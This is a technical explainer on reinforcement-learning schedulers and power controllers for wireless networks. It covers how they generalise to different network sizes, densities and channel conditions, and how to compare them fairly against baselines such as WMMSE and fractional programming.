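# Reinforcement-learning controllers in wireless networks: behaviour outside training conditions, and how to test it

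## How learned scheduling and power control work, and what can change after training

Radio resource management determines who transmits in a wireless network, when, and how strongly. The transmitters are access points (base stations in a mobile network), each serving a group of users such as phones, sensors or vehicles. Time is divided into short slots, about a millisecond long in 4G and 5G. In each slot, scheduling determines which user an access point serves, and power control determines how much power it uses for that user, which can be zero.

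For decades, engineers have made these choices with fixed rules and optimisation algorithms. Since about 2018, researchers have also trained neural networks to make them using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error against a numerical score. The trained neural network is the controller or, in machine-learning terms, the policy. Demirel, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* that training on a live network is costly and often impractical. Training therefore mostly happens in a simulator. The controller then runs in networks with different numbers of transmitters, traffic and radio conditions, where the right decision may be different.

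### Interference and data rate

Neighbouring access points usually reuse the same radio spectrum, so a transmission to one user also reaches the users of other access points, as interference. The strength of any received signal is the transmit power multiplied by a channel gain. The gain falls with distance (path loss), falls again behind walls and hills (shadowing), and fluctuates from moment to moment as reflected copies of the signal reinforce or cancel one another (fading). A user's signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, or SINR, compares the wanted signal with everything else:

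SINR = wanted signal power / (total interference power + noise power)

The data rate follows from it:

rate = log₂(1 + SINR), in bits per second per hertz of bandwidth (bits/s/Hz)

This is Shannon's capacity formula, an upper limit that real equipment approaches but does not reach. Nasir and Guo (2018) capped the SINR in their simulations at 30 dB, a ratio of 1,000, to allow for the finite precision of digital receivers. Their paper, *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Power Allocation in Wireless Networks*, is among the earliest work on learned power control. Because the formula is logarithmic, doubling the SINR adds only about one bit once the SINR is high.

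In a simple example, two access points serve one user each. Each user receives the wanted signal at strength 100, against noise of 1. The users stand near the border between the two coverage areas, so the other access point's signal arrives at strength 50. If both access points transmit, each user has an SINR of 100/51, or 1.96, and a rate of log₂(2.96), or 1.57 bits/s/Hz, for a total of about 3.1. If the access points take turns instead, the active one's user has an SINR of 100 and a rate of 6.66. Since one access point is always on, the network's total is also 6.66, more than double the total when both transmit.

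If a wall between the two areas cuts the interference to 2 and nothing else changes, each user has an SINR of 33.3 and a rate of 5.10 when both transmit, for a total of about 10.2. Taking turns still gives 6.7, so transmitting together is now better. The two options give equal totals when the interference is about 10. A rule of always transmitting together loses 53% of the attainable total at the border without the wall, and a rule of always taking turns loses 35% with it.

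The same thing happens in larger networks. A layout is one random placement of access points and users, with the channels between them. *Resource Management in Wireless Networks via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Naderializadeh, Sydir and colleagues, 2020) describes layouts in which every user is close to an access point, and the best policy is to transmit in every slot. When all the users cluster at the borders, neighbouring access points should avoid transmitting together. When users are scattered throughout, the best choices follow no simple rule, so a learned controller might be worth using.

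### Totals, worst-served users and fairness

The total in the example is the sum-rate, which is the sum of all users' average rates over time. It is a poor measure to use alone. In the border layout, permanently switching off one access point gives the same sum-rate as taking turns, 6.7, but leaves one user with nothing. Studies therefore also report the 5th-percentile rate, which is the average rate that 95% of users reach or exceed. It describes users at the edge of coverage and tends to fall when the sum-rate rises, because time spent on a user with a weak channel yields fewer bits.

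Schedulers commonly balance the two aims with the proportional-fairness ratio, which is a user's currently achievable rate divided by that user's past average rate. Suppose one user could receive 6 bits/s/Hz now and has averaged 3, while another could receive 2 and has averaged 0.5. Their ratios are 2 and 4, so the scheduler serves the second user first, even though its current rate is lower. While a user waits, its average rate falls and its ratio rises until it is served. The average is usually a moving average. Naderializadeh and colleagues gave the newest slot a weight of 1%.

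Nasir and Guo explain that if a scheduler weights each user's rate by one over that user's past average and maximises the weighted total in each slot, it maximises the sum of the logarithms of the users' average rates. The logarithm falls steeply as an average approaches zero, so starving a user greatly reduces this objective, whereas it may not reduce the plain sum-rate at all.

### Learning from a reward

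In reinforcement learning, a decision-making program called the agent interacts repeatedly with an environment, in this case a simulated network. In each time slot, the agent receives an observation, which is a list of radio measurements, and selects an action, such as which user to schedule and at what power. The environment then advances by one slot and returns a reward, a numerical score for the result. Training adjusts the policy, the mapping from observations to actions, to increase the total reward over time.

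Q-learning is one widespread way of doing this. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward that follows from taking action a in situation s, where each further step into the future counts for less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. After every slot the algorithm moves the old estimate a small step α towards what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [reward + γ × the highest Q available in the next situation]

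The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to test untried actions. If there are only a few situations, the estimates fit in a table. Channel gains vary continuously, so a table would need infinitely many entries, and a deep Q-network uses a neural network instead. The network also produces estimates for situations that never came up in training, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that those estimates are good.

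How much of this machinery a radio problem needs depends on how much current actions affect later states. Nasir and Guo set γ to only 0.5 because fading weakens the link between an agent's action and its later rewards. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba, 2026) studied the extreme case, in which the simulator draws new channel gains in every slot, independently of everything before. The next state then does not depend on the action, so the problem reduces to a contextual bandit, in which the controller only has to pick the best action for the present slot. Across ten training runs, a plain deep Q-network's average throughput was statistically indistinguishable from that of giving every user constant, equal power. A simpler network that predicted only the immediate reward did better. These results come from a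 single small cell without interference, so they do not establish how well learned power control works in general. They do suggest checking whether a test's simulated channel has any memory and whether the comparison includes a simple rule such as equal power.

### One agent per access point

A single central agent quickly becomes impractical as the network grows, because the number of joint actions rises exponentially with the number of users. With four power levels per user, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 joint actions for five users and more than a million for ten. The agent would also need fresh measurements from the whole network in every slot. Nasir and Guo therefore made each transmitter a separate agent that selects its power using its own measurements and those of a few neighbours. Naderializadeh and colleagues took the same approach to controlling scheduling and power together.

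When many agents learn at the same time, each one's environment includes the others, whose behaviour changes during training. An action that earned a high reward early on may therefore earn less later, even if the channels are the same. The usual remedy is centralised training with distributed execution. A central trainer uses the experience of all the agents to train one neural network, and every access point runs a copy of it. The copies receive different inputs, so one access point may transmit while its neighbour does not.

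Nasir and Guo's neural network was small, with 57 inputs, ten outputs (one for each power level) and 36,150 adjustable parameters. Training lasted 40,000 slots of 20 milliseconds, about 13 minutes of simulated time, and the trainer sent out updated parameters every 100 slots. The test then ran with frozen parameters and no random exploration. A frozen controller still responds to new measurements, but the rule it uses to choose a power level no longer changes.

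The reward has to make independent agents serve a common goal. In Nasir and Guo's design, an agent's reward is its own link's weighted rate minus the rate that its interference takes from neighbouring links. An agent that does not transmit receives zero. In the two-transmitter example, suppose the weights are equal and the other access point is transmitting. If an agent at the border also transmits, its own user gains 1.57 and the other user loses 5.09 (a drop from 6.66 to 1.57). The reward is about −3.5, so it is better not to transmit. Behind the wall, the gain is 5.10 and the loss is 1.56, so the reward is about +3.5. Training on both layouts can therefore teach one network to transmit in one case and hold back in the other, provided that its measurements distinguish the two. If training covers only the layouts with walls, the reward for transmitting is always positive, so nothing in training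 teaches the network to hold back.

### The baselines

A controller's score means little without a baseline, a non-learned method run on the same layouts. Two baselines need no optimisation. In full reuse, or full power everywhere, every access point transmits at maximum power in every slot, typically to the user with the highest proportional-fairness ratio. In time-division multiplexing, or taking turns, only one access point in the network transmits at a time, to a single user. Each baseline performs very well in one half of the two-transmitter example and badly in the other.

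The other common baselines work on the power-control problem directly. The problem is hard because each link's power appears in the numerator of its own SINR and in the denominator of every other link's. Nasir and Guo cite a proof that it is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known for finding the exact best answer in large networks, so practical methods find a good answer that may not be the best.

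WMMSE (weighted minimum mean square error) replaces the problem with an equivalent one, which is to minimise a weighted sum of the errors in the received signals. It repeatedly minimises this sum and updates the weights. *Signal Processing and Optimal Resource Allocation for the Interference Channel* (2012) sets out the equivalence, and Iradukunda and colleagues call WMMSE the standard classical baseline wherever interference limits the network.

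Shen and Yu (2018) applied fractional programming to this problem in *Fractional Programming for Communication Systems*. The method replaces each SINR ratio A/B with 2y√A − y²B, where y is an extra variable. This expression equals the original ratio when y = (√A)/B, but it puts A and B in separate terms. Alternating between updating y and updating the powers turns one intractable problem into a series of tractable ones. The series ends at a stationary point, where no small change in the powers brings a first-order improvement. Shen and Yu (2025) stress in their review *Quadratic Transform for Fractional Programming in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that this point need not be the best overall. A learned controller can therefore beat WMMSE or fractional programming without being optimal.

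ITLinQ, or information-theoretic link scheduling, lets links transmit together only if the interference between them is weak enough to treat as noise with little loss. Naderializadeh and Avestimehr (2013) introduced it in *ITLinQ* for direct links between devices. In the version that Naderializadeh and colleagues used as a baseline, an access point may join those already active if the interference-to-noise ratio in both directions stays below its own signal-to-noise ratio raised to the power 0.4. For a signal of 100 and noise of 1, that threshold is 6.3. The rule correctly silences one access point when the interference is 50 and correctly lets both transmit when it is 2. It is slightly too cautious between 6.3 and the true break-even point of about 10, where it silences one access point although both should transmit.

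These methods differ in how much information they need. WMMSE and fractional programming, in their standard form, need the current gain of every channel in the network, including those between access points and other access points' users. In Nasir and Guo's test with 19 links and transmitters 200 metres apart, fractional programming reached 2.94 bits/s/Hz per link with perfect, instantaneous channel data and 2.75 with data one slot (20 milliseconds) old. Transmitting at full power on every link gave 1.94. A test report should state how old the baseline's channel data is, because a one-slot delay can determine whether a learned controller "beats fractional programming".

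### Train-test mismatch

Train-test mismatch is any difference between the conditions in which a controller trained and those in which it runs. The general form of the idea comes from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Let a context c be everything that fixes one environment: in a radio network, the positions, the channel model, the load and so on. Training draws contexts from one set, C_train, and testing draws them from another, C_test. The score that counts is

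test score of policy π = average, over contexts c in C_test, of the total reward that π collects in c

and the generalisation gap is the same average over C_train minus the average over C_test. If the controller gets no further training before the test, a good score is zero-shot generalisation. The move from a simulator to physical radios fits the same scheme, with simulated contexts in one set and real ones in the other.

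The gap between training and test performance is easy to misread, as the two-transmitter example shows. A controller trained only behind the wall learns to transmit always and gets a total of 10.2 there. At the border it gets 3.1, a gap of 7.1. Taking turns is the better rule at the border, but it reaches only 6.7, so about half of the gap comes from the harder layout and half from the wrong decision. A controller that always takes turns gets 6.7 in both places, so its gap is zero, but behind the wall it gives up about a third of what the network could carry.

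A controller may also score poorly on new layouts for reasons other than their newness. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (2026) tests this for radio links between vehicles. Controllers for 16 agents, trained on many layouts, had done badly on nine unseen ones. Performance stayed low when those nine were added to the training set, mainly because one policy could not do well across so many different layouts, seen or unseen. More training data of the same kind would not obviously fix that, so it is worth running this check before blaming a mismatch between training and test layouts.

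The formal scheme assumes that the context stays fixed during an episode (one run of the simulation), but conditions in real networks change over time. Demirel and colleagues at the equipment maker Ericsson sort the relevant information by how fast it changes: static (site positions, configuration), semi-static (traffic load) and dynamic (the channel within a second). In a short test, the static and semi-static parts can serve as the context, while the controller should respond to the dynamic part from slot to slot.

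### What can differ

Network size is the number of access points or links, and density is how many of them, or how many users, there are per unit area. When a network grows outwards at constant density, each access point has much the same neighbours as before. Adding access points within a fixed area increases both size and density and brings the interferers closer, which reversed the answer in the example.

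Real traffic usually differs from the simulator's, since many studies, including Nasir and Guo's, assume full-buffer traffic, meaning that every user always has data waiting. In a working network, some access points have nothing to send for stretches of time, so interference varies with demand. A controller trained on full buffers was not exposed in training to neighbours that were silent because their queues were empty.

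The channel can differ from training in its path loss, shadowing or fading speed. In Nasir and Guo's model, with slots of 20 milliseconds, the correlation between the fading in one slot and the next is 0.64 at a Doppler frequency of 10 Hz (a measure of how fast users move) and would be 0.90 at 5 Hz. A controller trained among slow users can learn to rely heavily on the last measurement, which causes errors when users move faster.

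Hardware and configuration can also change after training. Demirel and colleagues mention antenna type and geometry, the mix of large and small cells, carrier frequency, bandwidth, transmit power and the chipsets in users' devices. Some of these alter the physics of the network. Others alter only the controller's inputs, because a device may report a measurement late or not support it at all. The controller then acts on inaccurate or missing information, even if the network is otherwise like the one it was trained on.

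An operator could in principle retrain for each of these changes. Demirel and colleagues argue that maintaining a separate model for each of thousands of cells would be a heavy burden, and that the models could behave inconsistently. The zero-shot survey adds that where safety requires extensive verification before a model is used, every update would probably mean verifying it again. These are reasons to prefer a single frozen controller that works everywhere, but they also make a hidden failure more serious, because every site would have the same weakness.

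In a public mobile network, the calls that fail can include emergency calls. During an outage at the Australian operator Optus in September 2025, ordinary voice calls still connected by another route while calls to the emergency number failed, RNZ (2025) reported. AAP reported that 455 of 605 emergency calls did not connect. The cause was a mishandled network upgrade, and the regulator, ACMA (2026), has since taken the company to court. At Telstra, another Australian operator, maintenance on a timing system set off an outage in July 2026 that also affected some emergency calls, according to the company's *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage*. Neither account attributes the outage to a learned controller. But the Optus case shows that emergency calls can fail while most other calls connect. A scheduling controller could cause a similar failure on a smaller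 scale if it left a caller at the edge of coverage unserved while increasing the sum-rate.

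## Designing a controller that can run on a network of a different size

A controller must be able to run on a network of a different size before it can be tested there. A fully connected neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, and each input has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a new user joins, the neural network has no input for that user's measurements and no output for scheduling that user. Yet the number of users changes through the day, and the number of neighbouring access points differs from site to site.

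Some designers compress the situation around each access point into a fixed-length summary. Others use graph neural networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every access point or link. Either design produces a decision for every access point in a network of any size, but this is little evidence that the decisions are good.

### Keeping a fixed number of users and neighbours

Naderializadeh and colleagues build the summary afresh in every slot. Each access point ranks its own users by proportional-fairness ratio and keeps the top k. For each of them it records two numbers, the SINR and a weight, which is one over the user's past average rate. It then adds the same numbers from the n access points that are physically closest. With 2k numbers from each of n + 1 access points, the total is

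number of inputs = 2(n + 1)k

or 24 for three users and three neighbours. One output stands for silence, and there is one more for every combination of a listed user and a positive power level. With p power levels, that makes 1 + pk outputs. The main experiments had four, because an access point could only transmit at full power or not at all.

A user outside the top three eventually enters the list, because its ratio rises while it waits. In networks with 4 access points and 24 users, the trained controller usually stayed silent or served the user at the top of the list, and rarely picked the other two. It had mostly learned when to stay silent, while the ranking, a conventional rule that works for any number of users, largely determined whom to serve. For comparison, Naderializadeh and colleagues fixed the number of users at six per access point and gave the controller all six, unranked,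 which took 48 inputs and 7 outputs. The sum-rate and 5th-percentile rate stayed within 6% of those of the ranked version. A controller can therefore learn to schedule without the ranking, but it needs the ranking to handle a varying number of users.

A drawback of ranking users is that no input follows the same user over time, since a user may be first in one slot and third in the next. A neural network with memory could in principle predict a user's channel from old, delayed measurements, but Naderializadeh and colleagues expect that it would need all users in a constant order. That would bring back the original problem of handling a varying number of users.

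Each agent in Nasir and Guo's design controls the power of one link, so it needs a list of neighbours but no list of users. Seven inputs describe the link itself: its last power, its past average rate, its last rate, and the two latest measurements of its channel and of the interference it receives. Six inputs describe each of c interferers, three for the current slot and three for the previous one. Four more describe each of c links that the agent disturbs. The total is 7 + 10c, or 57 with c = 5. An agent ranks its interferers by received power, and the links it disturbs by its share of the interference there. An agent that is not transmitting disturbs no links, so it keeps the list of disturbed links from the last slot in which it transmitted.

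Ranking interfering access points by received power is safer than ranking them by distance. In the simulator of Naderializadeh and colleagues, path loss within 100 metres grows with the square of the distance, so an access point twice as far away is on average 6 dB weaker. But shadowing has a standard deviation of 7 dB. If it is independent on the two links, the farther access point is the stronger interferer about 27% of the time. A list of the nearest access points can therefore omit the strongest interferer.

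### When more neighbours matter than fit

Both designs measure the total interference at an access point's own users, including interference from access points outside the list, but they lose information about the harm it does to others. Suppose transmitting adds 3 bits/s/Hz for an agent's own user and reduces the rate of each affected neighbour by 0.4. With five affected neighbours, the loss is 2 and the reward is +1, so the agent should transmit. With ten, the loss is 4 and the reward is −1, so it should stay silent. If the list holds five neighbours, the neighbour inputs can be identical in both cases.

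Nasir and Guo's reward counts the harm to all affected neighbours, including those the agent cannot observe, so during training the agent can learn to allow for a typical amount of hidden harm. That amount fits the density of the training network. In a denser network the hidden harm is greater, and the agent's main remaining clue to it is the higher interference at its own user. Nasir and Guo's claim of scalability concerns only the amount of computation, and it is limited to networks where the number of links per unit area stays below a fixed bound.

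To see how many neighbours matter, Naderializadeh and colleagues calculated the users' mean SINR with interference from only the nearest access point, then the nearest two, and so on, for 4 to 10 access points in a square 500 metres wide. The nearest interferer lowered the SINR by far the most, and the SINR levelled off as more were added. This supports a short list of neighbours for the average user, but a mean can hide the few users who receive many moderately strong interfering signals, whom the 5th-percentile rate is meant to capture.

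The choice of n also interacts with the training network. With four access points and three listed neighbours, every agent has information from the whole network. With ten access points, six of the other nine are missing from its inputs. A controller trained on four access points has therefore never experienced interference from outside its list. (One of the two types of controller trained this way did lose 5th-percentile rate on larger networks, though no experiment isolated the cause.)

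### Padding empty places

When there are fewer users or neighbours than places on the list, the remaining inputs need placeholder values. Naderializadeh and colleagues enter a weight of 0 and an SINR of −60 dB for a missing user. If the controller selects that user, the access point does not transmit, and the reward in training is zero. Nasir and Guo add "virtual noise agents", which have a negative weight, a negative rate and channel gains of zero.

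Padding values only work as intended if they occur in training. If every access point in the training layouts has at least three users, the controller first sees padded inputs in the test and has not learned to ignore them. Treating an invalid choice as a decision not to transmit prevents a crash but wastes the slot. A network-wide average can easily hide these wasted slots, so it helps to count invalid choices separately in a test.

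### Rescaling the inputs

Neural networks learn poorly when their inputs have very different ranges, so designers rescale the measurements first. Nasir and Guo use constants that depend on quantities such as the maximum transmit power and the largest path loss within a cell. Naderializadeh and colleagues simulate network layouts under simple baseline schedulers, collect the users' SINRs and weights, and find 20 evenly spaced percentiles of each, from the lowest value to the highest. The controller then receives each measurement's position among those percentiles, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5.

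The following invented example has five percentiles (the minimum, the quartiles and the maximum) instead of 20.

| Input to the neural network | SINR in a sparse network | SINR in a dense network |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | below −5 dB | below −12 dB |
| −0.3 | −5 to 5 dB | −12 to −2 dB |
| −0.1 | 5 to 12 dB | −2 to 4 dB |
| 0.1 | 12 to 20 dB | 4 to 11 dB |
| 0.3 | 20 to 35 dB | 11 to 28 dB |
| 0.5 | 35 dB or more | 28 dB or more |

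A user with 15 dB in the sparse network and a user with 8 dB in the dense one both produce an input of 0.1. The inputs have nearly the same distribution everywhere, so a controller trained in the sparse network does not receive unfamiliar values in the dense one. But the input no longer contains the absolute level. Those two users could receive 5.0 and 2.9 bits/s/Hz, and the controller cannot tell them apart by this input.

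In an extreme case, that could remove the difference the decision depends on. In the earlier example of two access points, a user's SINR when both transmit is 2.9 dB at the border and 15.2 dB behind the wall. If one deployment consisted of border layouts and another of walled ones, each with its own table, a typical user would produce an input near zero in both, even though the right decisions would be opposite.

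Naderializadeh and colleagues write that the data for the table come from "the actual train/test deployment", so they compute a new table when they move a controller to a network of another density. The weights of the neural network stay frozen, but the controller as a whole changes, because it uses the table to turn raw measurements into decisions. The test is not strictly zero-shot, because the controller uses information collected in the test conditions. Some would still call it zero-shot, since the controller gets no further training with rewards. The result describes a controller recalibrated on the new network, and the test did not cover running it there with the old table.

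An operator could recalibrate the table in a working network by running the existing scheduler for a while and recording the measurements. But if that scheduler keeps every access point transmitting, the recorded SINRs will be lower than those under a controller that sometimes silences a neighbour. The table also goes out of date as the load changes. Naderializadeh and colleagues found that using between 10 and 100 percentiles at test time changed the results by no more than 3%, so the table's resolution hardly matters. However, they don't report a test that used the original table from training. Testing the same layouts with that table and with a locally measured one would show how much of the performance depends on local data.

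### Graph neural networks

A controller for a whole network could in principle take every channel gain as an input, but 10 links have 100 gains and 30 links have 900. *Graph Neural Networks for Scalable Radio Resource Management* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which a fully connected neural network fell 2% short of WMMSE with 10 users and 12% short with 30.

A graph neural network treats the wireless network as a graph. Each link (a transmitter and its user) is a node, and each interference channel between two links is an edge. In its simplest form, one layer of the neural network computes

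new value at node i = γ(a × own value + b × sum over neighbours j of [gain from j to i × value at j])

where γ is a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The weights a and b are the same at every node, so this layer has two weights for five links or for five thousand. Suppose a is 1, b is −0.02 and every node starts with the value 1. At the border, with interference of 50, the result is 0, and the transmitter stays silent. Behind the wall, with interference of 2, it is 0.96, or nearly full power. Ten neighbours contributing 5 each also give 0, and no neighbour drops out for lack of a place on a list.

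In practice each node holds several values, and the network has several layers. The second layer brings in information from the neighbours' neighbours, and each further layer reaches one step further. If the access points run the graph network themselves, each layer needs a round of messages between them, and the channels change while this happens. Designers also choose which edges to include. Shen and colleagues limit the number by drawing an edge only where a transmitter is within a set distance of the other link's receiver. Demirel and colleagues do so by using only the serving cell and its eight strongest neighbours. Their graph networks outperformed plain networks by 30% in nine-cell deployments.

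Shen, Shi and Zhang (2019) published an early version for power control in *A Graph Neural Network Approach for Scalable Wireless Power Control*, as did Eisen and Ribeiro (2019) in *Optimal Wireless Resource Allocation with Random Edge Graph Neural Networks*. Eisen and Ribeiro train their network by trying an allocation, observing the result and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. Much of the other work on graph networks trains them directly on a known formula for the data rate. The question of size is the same for both training methods because it concerns the structure of the neural network.

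### What relabelling guarantees

The property that authors most often give as the reason for transfer is permutation equivariance. Let H be the table of channel gains, f(H) the powers that the controller selects, and π a renumbering of the links. Then

f(πH) = πf(H)

If links 1 and 2 swap numbers, their powers swap too and nothing else changes. A fully connected neural network does not have this property. *Modular Meta-Learning for Power Control via Random Edge Graph Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the network's weights would have to be reordered to match the new numbering.

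Shen and colleagues prove that the set of near-optimal solutions to a radio resource management problem has this symmetry in general, though a single solution may not. The border example has two equally good solutions, in which one access point transmits and the other stays silent, and renumbering the access points turns one solution into the other. A graph network that returns a single answer must give two identical links the same power, so it cannot make them take turns if channel gains are its only input. Fading and unequal past rates normally break the tie if the controller receives them as inputs.

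Not every graph network has the right symmetry. In a mobile network, users belong to cells, so exchanging two users in the same cell is not equivalent to exchanging two users in different cells. *Learning Power Control for Cellular Systems with Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network* (Guo and Yang, 2020) shows that an existing graph network for several types of node did not satisfy the combination of symmetries of cellular power control.

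Equivariance relates networks of the same size, so it doesn't show how a controller trained on five links will perform when a sixth is added. Eisen and Ribeiro prove that weights that are optimal for one network are optimal for all its renumberings, and they expect transfer between networks that are "not far from permutations of each other". *Learning Decentralized Wireless Resource Allocations with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) likewise refers to transfer across networks of similar density. *Large-Scale Graph Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Control Systems* (2022) adds that a trained graph network can be deployed on another network but may not achieve the same performance there.

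In many experiments, the transfer still works well. The tutorial *Science-Informed Design of Deep Learning With Applications to Wireless Systems* (2024) reports that Eisen and Ribeiro's controllers, trained on 50 nodes, stayed near-optimal on 75 to 100. Wu, Sun and Yang (2022), in *Size Generalization for Resource Allocation with Graph Neural Networks*, cite results for graph neural networks that transferred from 50 transmitter–receiver pairs to 500 or 1,000. *Graph Neural Networks for Resource Allocation in Multi-Channel Wireless Networks* (2025) reports training on 10 pairs and testing on 15 to 30 in the same area, which also raised the density. The sum-rate was between 98.4% and 99.9% of what the same design could achieve in each setting.

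Those percentages measure how much performance the controller loses in the move, not how close the design comes to the best possible result. They also cover only the sum-rate. A follow-up, *Graph Neural Networks for Resource Allocation in Interference-limited Multi-Channel Wireless Networks with QoS Constraints* (2025), sets a minimum rate for users and considers how often the controller misses it, but its 99% figure for moving from 9 pairs to as many as 36 also covers only the sum-rate.

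### When the right decision depends on size

Wu and colleagues attribute much of graph networks' ability to transfer between sizes to how each node combines its neighbours' values. If each of 10 neighbours contributes 5, the sum is 50 and the mean is 5. With 20 neighbours, the sum rises to 100, which may be larger than any value in training. The mean is still 5, so the number of neighbours cannot be recovered from it. Wu and colleagues prove that as the number of users grows, a graph network that uses the mean approaches a rule for each user that does not depend on that number. Networks that use the sum or the maximum lack this property. The proof assumes that the users' measurements are independent and have the same distribution at every size, and that no other part of the neural network depends on the number of users.

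Applying the same rule at every network size helps only if the best rule also stays the same. For sum-rate power control, it nearly does. Wu and colleagues ran WMMSE on 100,000 random sets of channels at each of ten network sizes. From about 50 pairs upwards, the probability that a link with a given channel transmits at full power hardly changed. This is consistent with the successful transfers from 50 pairs. Some of those graph networks aggregated by sum or maximum, but their internal values could shift without changing the outcome because the decision was mostly between on and off.

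Wu and colleagues then tried a task in which the best rule does change with the number of users. A base station divides a fixed total power among its users and gives each some bandwidth. It must use as little bandwidth as possible while delivering every user's packets within a millisecond and losing at most one in 100,000. With more users, each gets less power and so needs more bandwidth. The table gives the share of users whose requirement the controller met and, in brackets, the bandwidth per user, calculated from the reported totals.

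| Controller | 10 users | 50 users | 200 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network using the mean, trained on 10 users | 100% (0.17 MHz) | 0% (0.17 MHz) | 0% (0.17 MHz) |
| The same design, trained on 200 users | 100% (0.27 MHz) | 100% (0.27 MHz) | 100% (0.27 MHz) |
| Redesigned graph network, trained on 10 users | 100% (0.17 MHz) | 100% (0.21 MHz) | 100% (0.27 MHz) |
| Fully connected network with padding, trained on 200 users | 98% (0.38 MHz) | 91% (0.34 MHz) | 100% (0.28 MHz) |

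The graph network trained on 10 users ran without errors with 50 and gave each user the same bandwidth as before. It used 18% less total bandwidth than the redesigned network, but every user fell short of its requirement. A test that reported only total bandwidth would have shown an 18% saving. Moving from 200 users to 10 was less harmful: the controller met every requirement but used about 60% more bandwidth than necessary. Padding also let the fully connected network run at every size, but its results were worse at most of them. It took nearly 14 hours to train, compared with 15 minutes for the redesigned graph network.

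The redesign adds a small neural network that takes the number of users as input and outputs a factor by which the bandwidth is multiplied. The main network was trained only on 10 users, but the small one was trained on every number from 1 to 200, so the complete controller had some information about every size in the test. A test report should therefore state the range of sizes on which each part was trained.

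### What a bound on size transfer covers

In *Scalability of Graph Neural Network Policies in Wireless Communication Networks*, Garcia Camargo, Wang and Ribeiro (2026) derive a more general guarantee for networks that grow outwards. It applies to graphs in which nodes have few neighbours. Several earlier theories apply to dense graphs, where a node's number of neighbours grows with the network. Those theories do not fit radio links whose interference fades with distance.

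The argument starts from a regular grid. In the middle of a grid, a node has the same surroundings whether there are 500 nodes or 5,000, so the same weights give it the same output. Near the edge, part of the neighbourhood is missing. With three layers that each reach one step, this affects nodes up to three from the edge, which is 228 of 484 nodes (47%) on a 22-by-22 grid and 28% on a 39-by-39 grid. The bound includes a term for this edge effect, which shrinks as the training network grows. A second term, for the difference between a real, irregular layout and the grid, does not shrink with size.

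The proof assumes layouts close to a grid, inputs with the same statistics throughout the network and sufficiently smooth filters (the weighted sums in each layer). In the experiments, nodes had about six neighbours on average at every size. Adding access points within a fixed area would change that number, so the result is little evidence that the controller would work at higher density. The bound also limits only the difference between the controller's outputs on the small and the large network. A controller could therefore satisfy it and still perform badly, for example by giving every node the same unsuitable constant power.

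Garcia Camargo and colleagues trained a graph network on 500 nodes and ran it on up to 3,000, with a power budget proportional to the number of nodes. Dividing their sum-rates by the number of nodes gives 1.70 at 500 nodes, 1.21 at 1,500 and 0.70 at 3,000, although the decline was uneven and the results at 3,000 varied widely. The controller left 6% of the power budget unused at 500 nodes and 28% at 3,000. In their comparison at 1,500 nodes, it still achieved higher rates than a version of WMMSE restricted to transmitting at one power level or staying silent, so a controller can beat its baseline at a new size even after losing some of the performance it had at the old one.

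## Measuring what a controller loses outside its training conditions

A tester can judge a controller on an unfamiliar network against several comparators, and the same result can look good against one and poor against another. Comparing the controller with a simple rule, such as full power everywhere, shows whether it is still better than no optimisation. Comparing it with the best practical non-learned method shows whether the operator should use that method instead. Comparing it with a controller retrained for the test network shows how much performance the controller lost because the network changed.

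Nasir and Guo's 2018 experiments include all of these comparators. These early experiments don't indicate the rates that current controllers achieve, but they show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of comparator.

### One controller, several verdicts

Nasir and Guo simulated 19 access points one kilometre apart, each with one user at a random position. They trained the matched controller from scratch on one layout for 40,000 slots, then froze it and tested it on the same layout for 5,000 slots (100 seconds). For the unmatched controller, they randomly picked one they had trained on a different layout, always with 19 links and a Doppler frequency of 10 Hz, and tested it without retraining it. They repeated the test with 50 and 100 links at the same spacing, so the network covered a larger area at the same density. Each result averages at least ten simulations with random starting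 conditions.

The practical non-learned method is fractional programming, which runs on a central computer using channel data one slot old. The table gives average rates per link in bits/s/Hz.

| Method | 19 links | 50 links | 100 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched controller | 2.78 | 2.28 | 1.92 |
| Unmatched controller, trained on 19 links | 2.50 | 1.99 | 1.68 |
| WMMSE with current channel data | 2.66 | 2.17 | 1.90 |
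| Fractional programming with data one slot old | 2.44 | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Full power on every link | 1.37 | 1.02 | 0.89 |

At 19 links, the unmatched controller scores 10% less than the matched one but 2.5% more than fractional programming with delayed data. At 100 links, it scores 12.5% less than the matched controller and 3.4% less than fractional programming, but its lead over full power grows from 82% to 89%. A tester who used only full power as the baseline would conclude that the controller works slightly better on the larger network, and would miss that an operator with 100 links would get a higher score from fractional programming.

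The unmatched controller's score fell by a third between 19 and 100 links, from 2.50 to 1.68, but most of that generalisation gap arises because the larger network is harder. Scores also fell by 31% for the matched controller and 35% for full power, because more users in a wider network have interfering access points on all sides.

The percentage also depends on the starting point. Full power delivers 1.37 bits/s/Hz without any learning, so only the part above that is the controller's contribution. The share of the gain that survives is

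retained gain = (unmatched − simple rule) / (matched − simple rule)

The learned controller keeps 80% of its benefit at 19 links (1.13/1.41) and 77% at 100 links (0.79/1.03). A 10% loss in data rate is therefore a 20% loss in that benefit.

### What makes a comparator fair

The matched controller's lead over fractional programming also shrank as the network grew, from 13.9% at 19 links to 10.3% at 100, so part of the unmatched controller's decline was not caused by its training conditions. Nasir and Guo attribute the shrinking lead to the design, in which each agent has information about only five interferers and five disturbed links. This accounts for slightly more than half of the unmatched controller's relative decline, and retraining at 100 links would have recovered only the rest. Without a matched controller in the test, developers could mistakenly attribute the whole decline to training.

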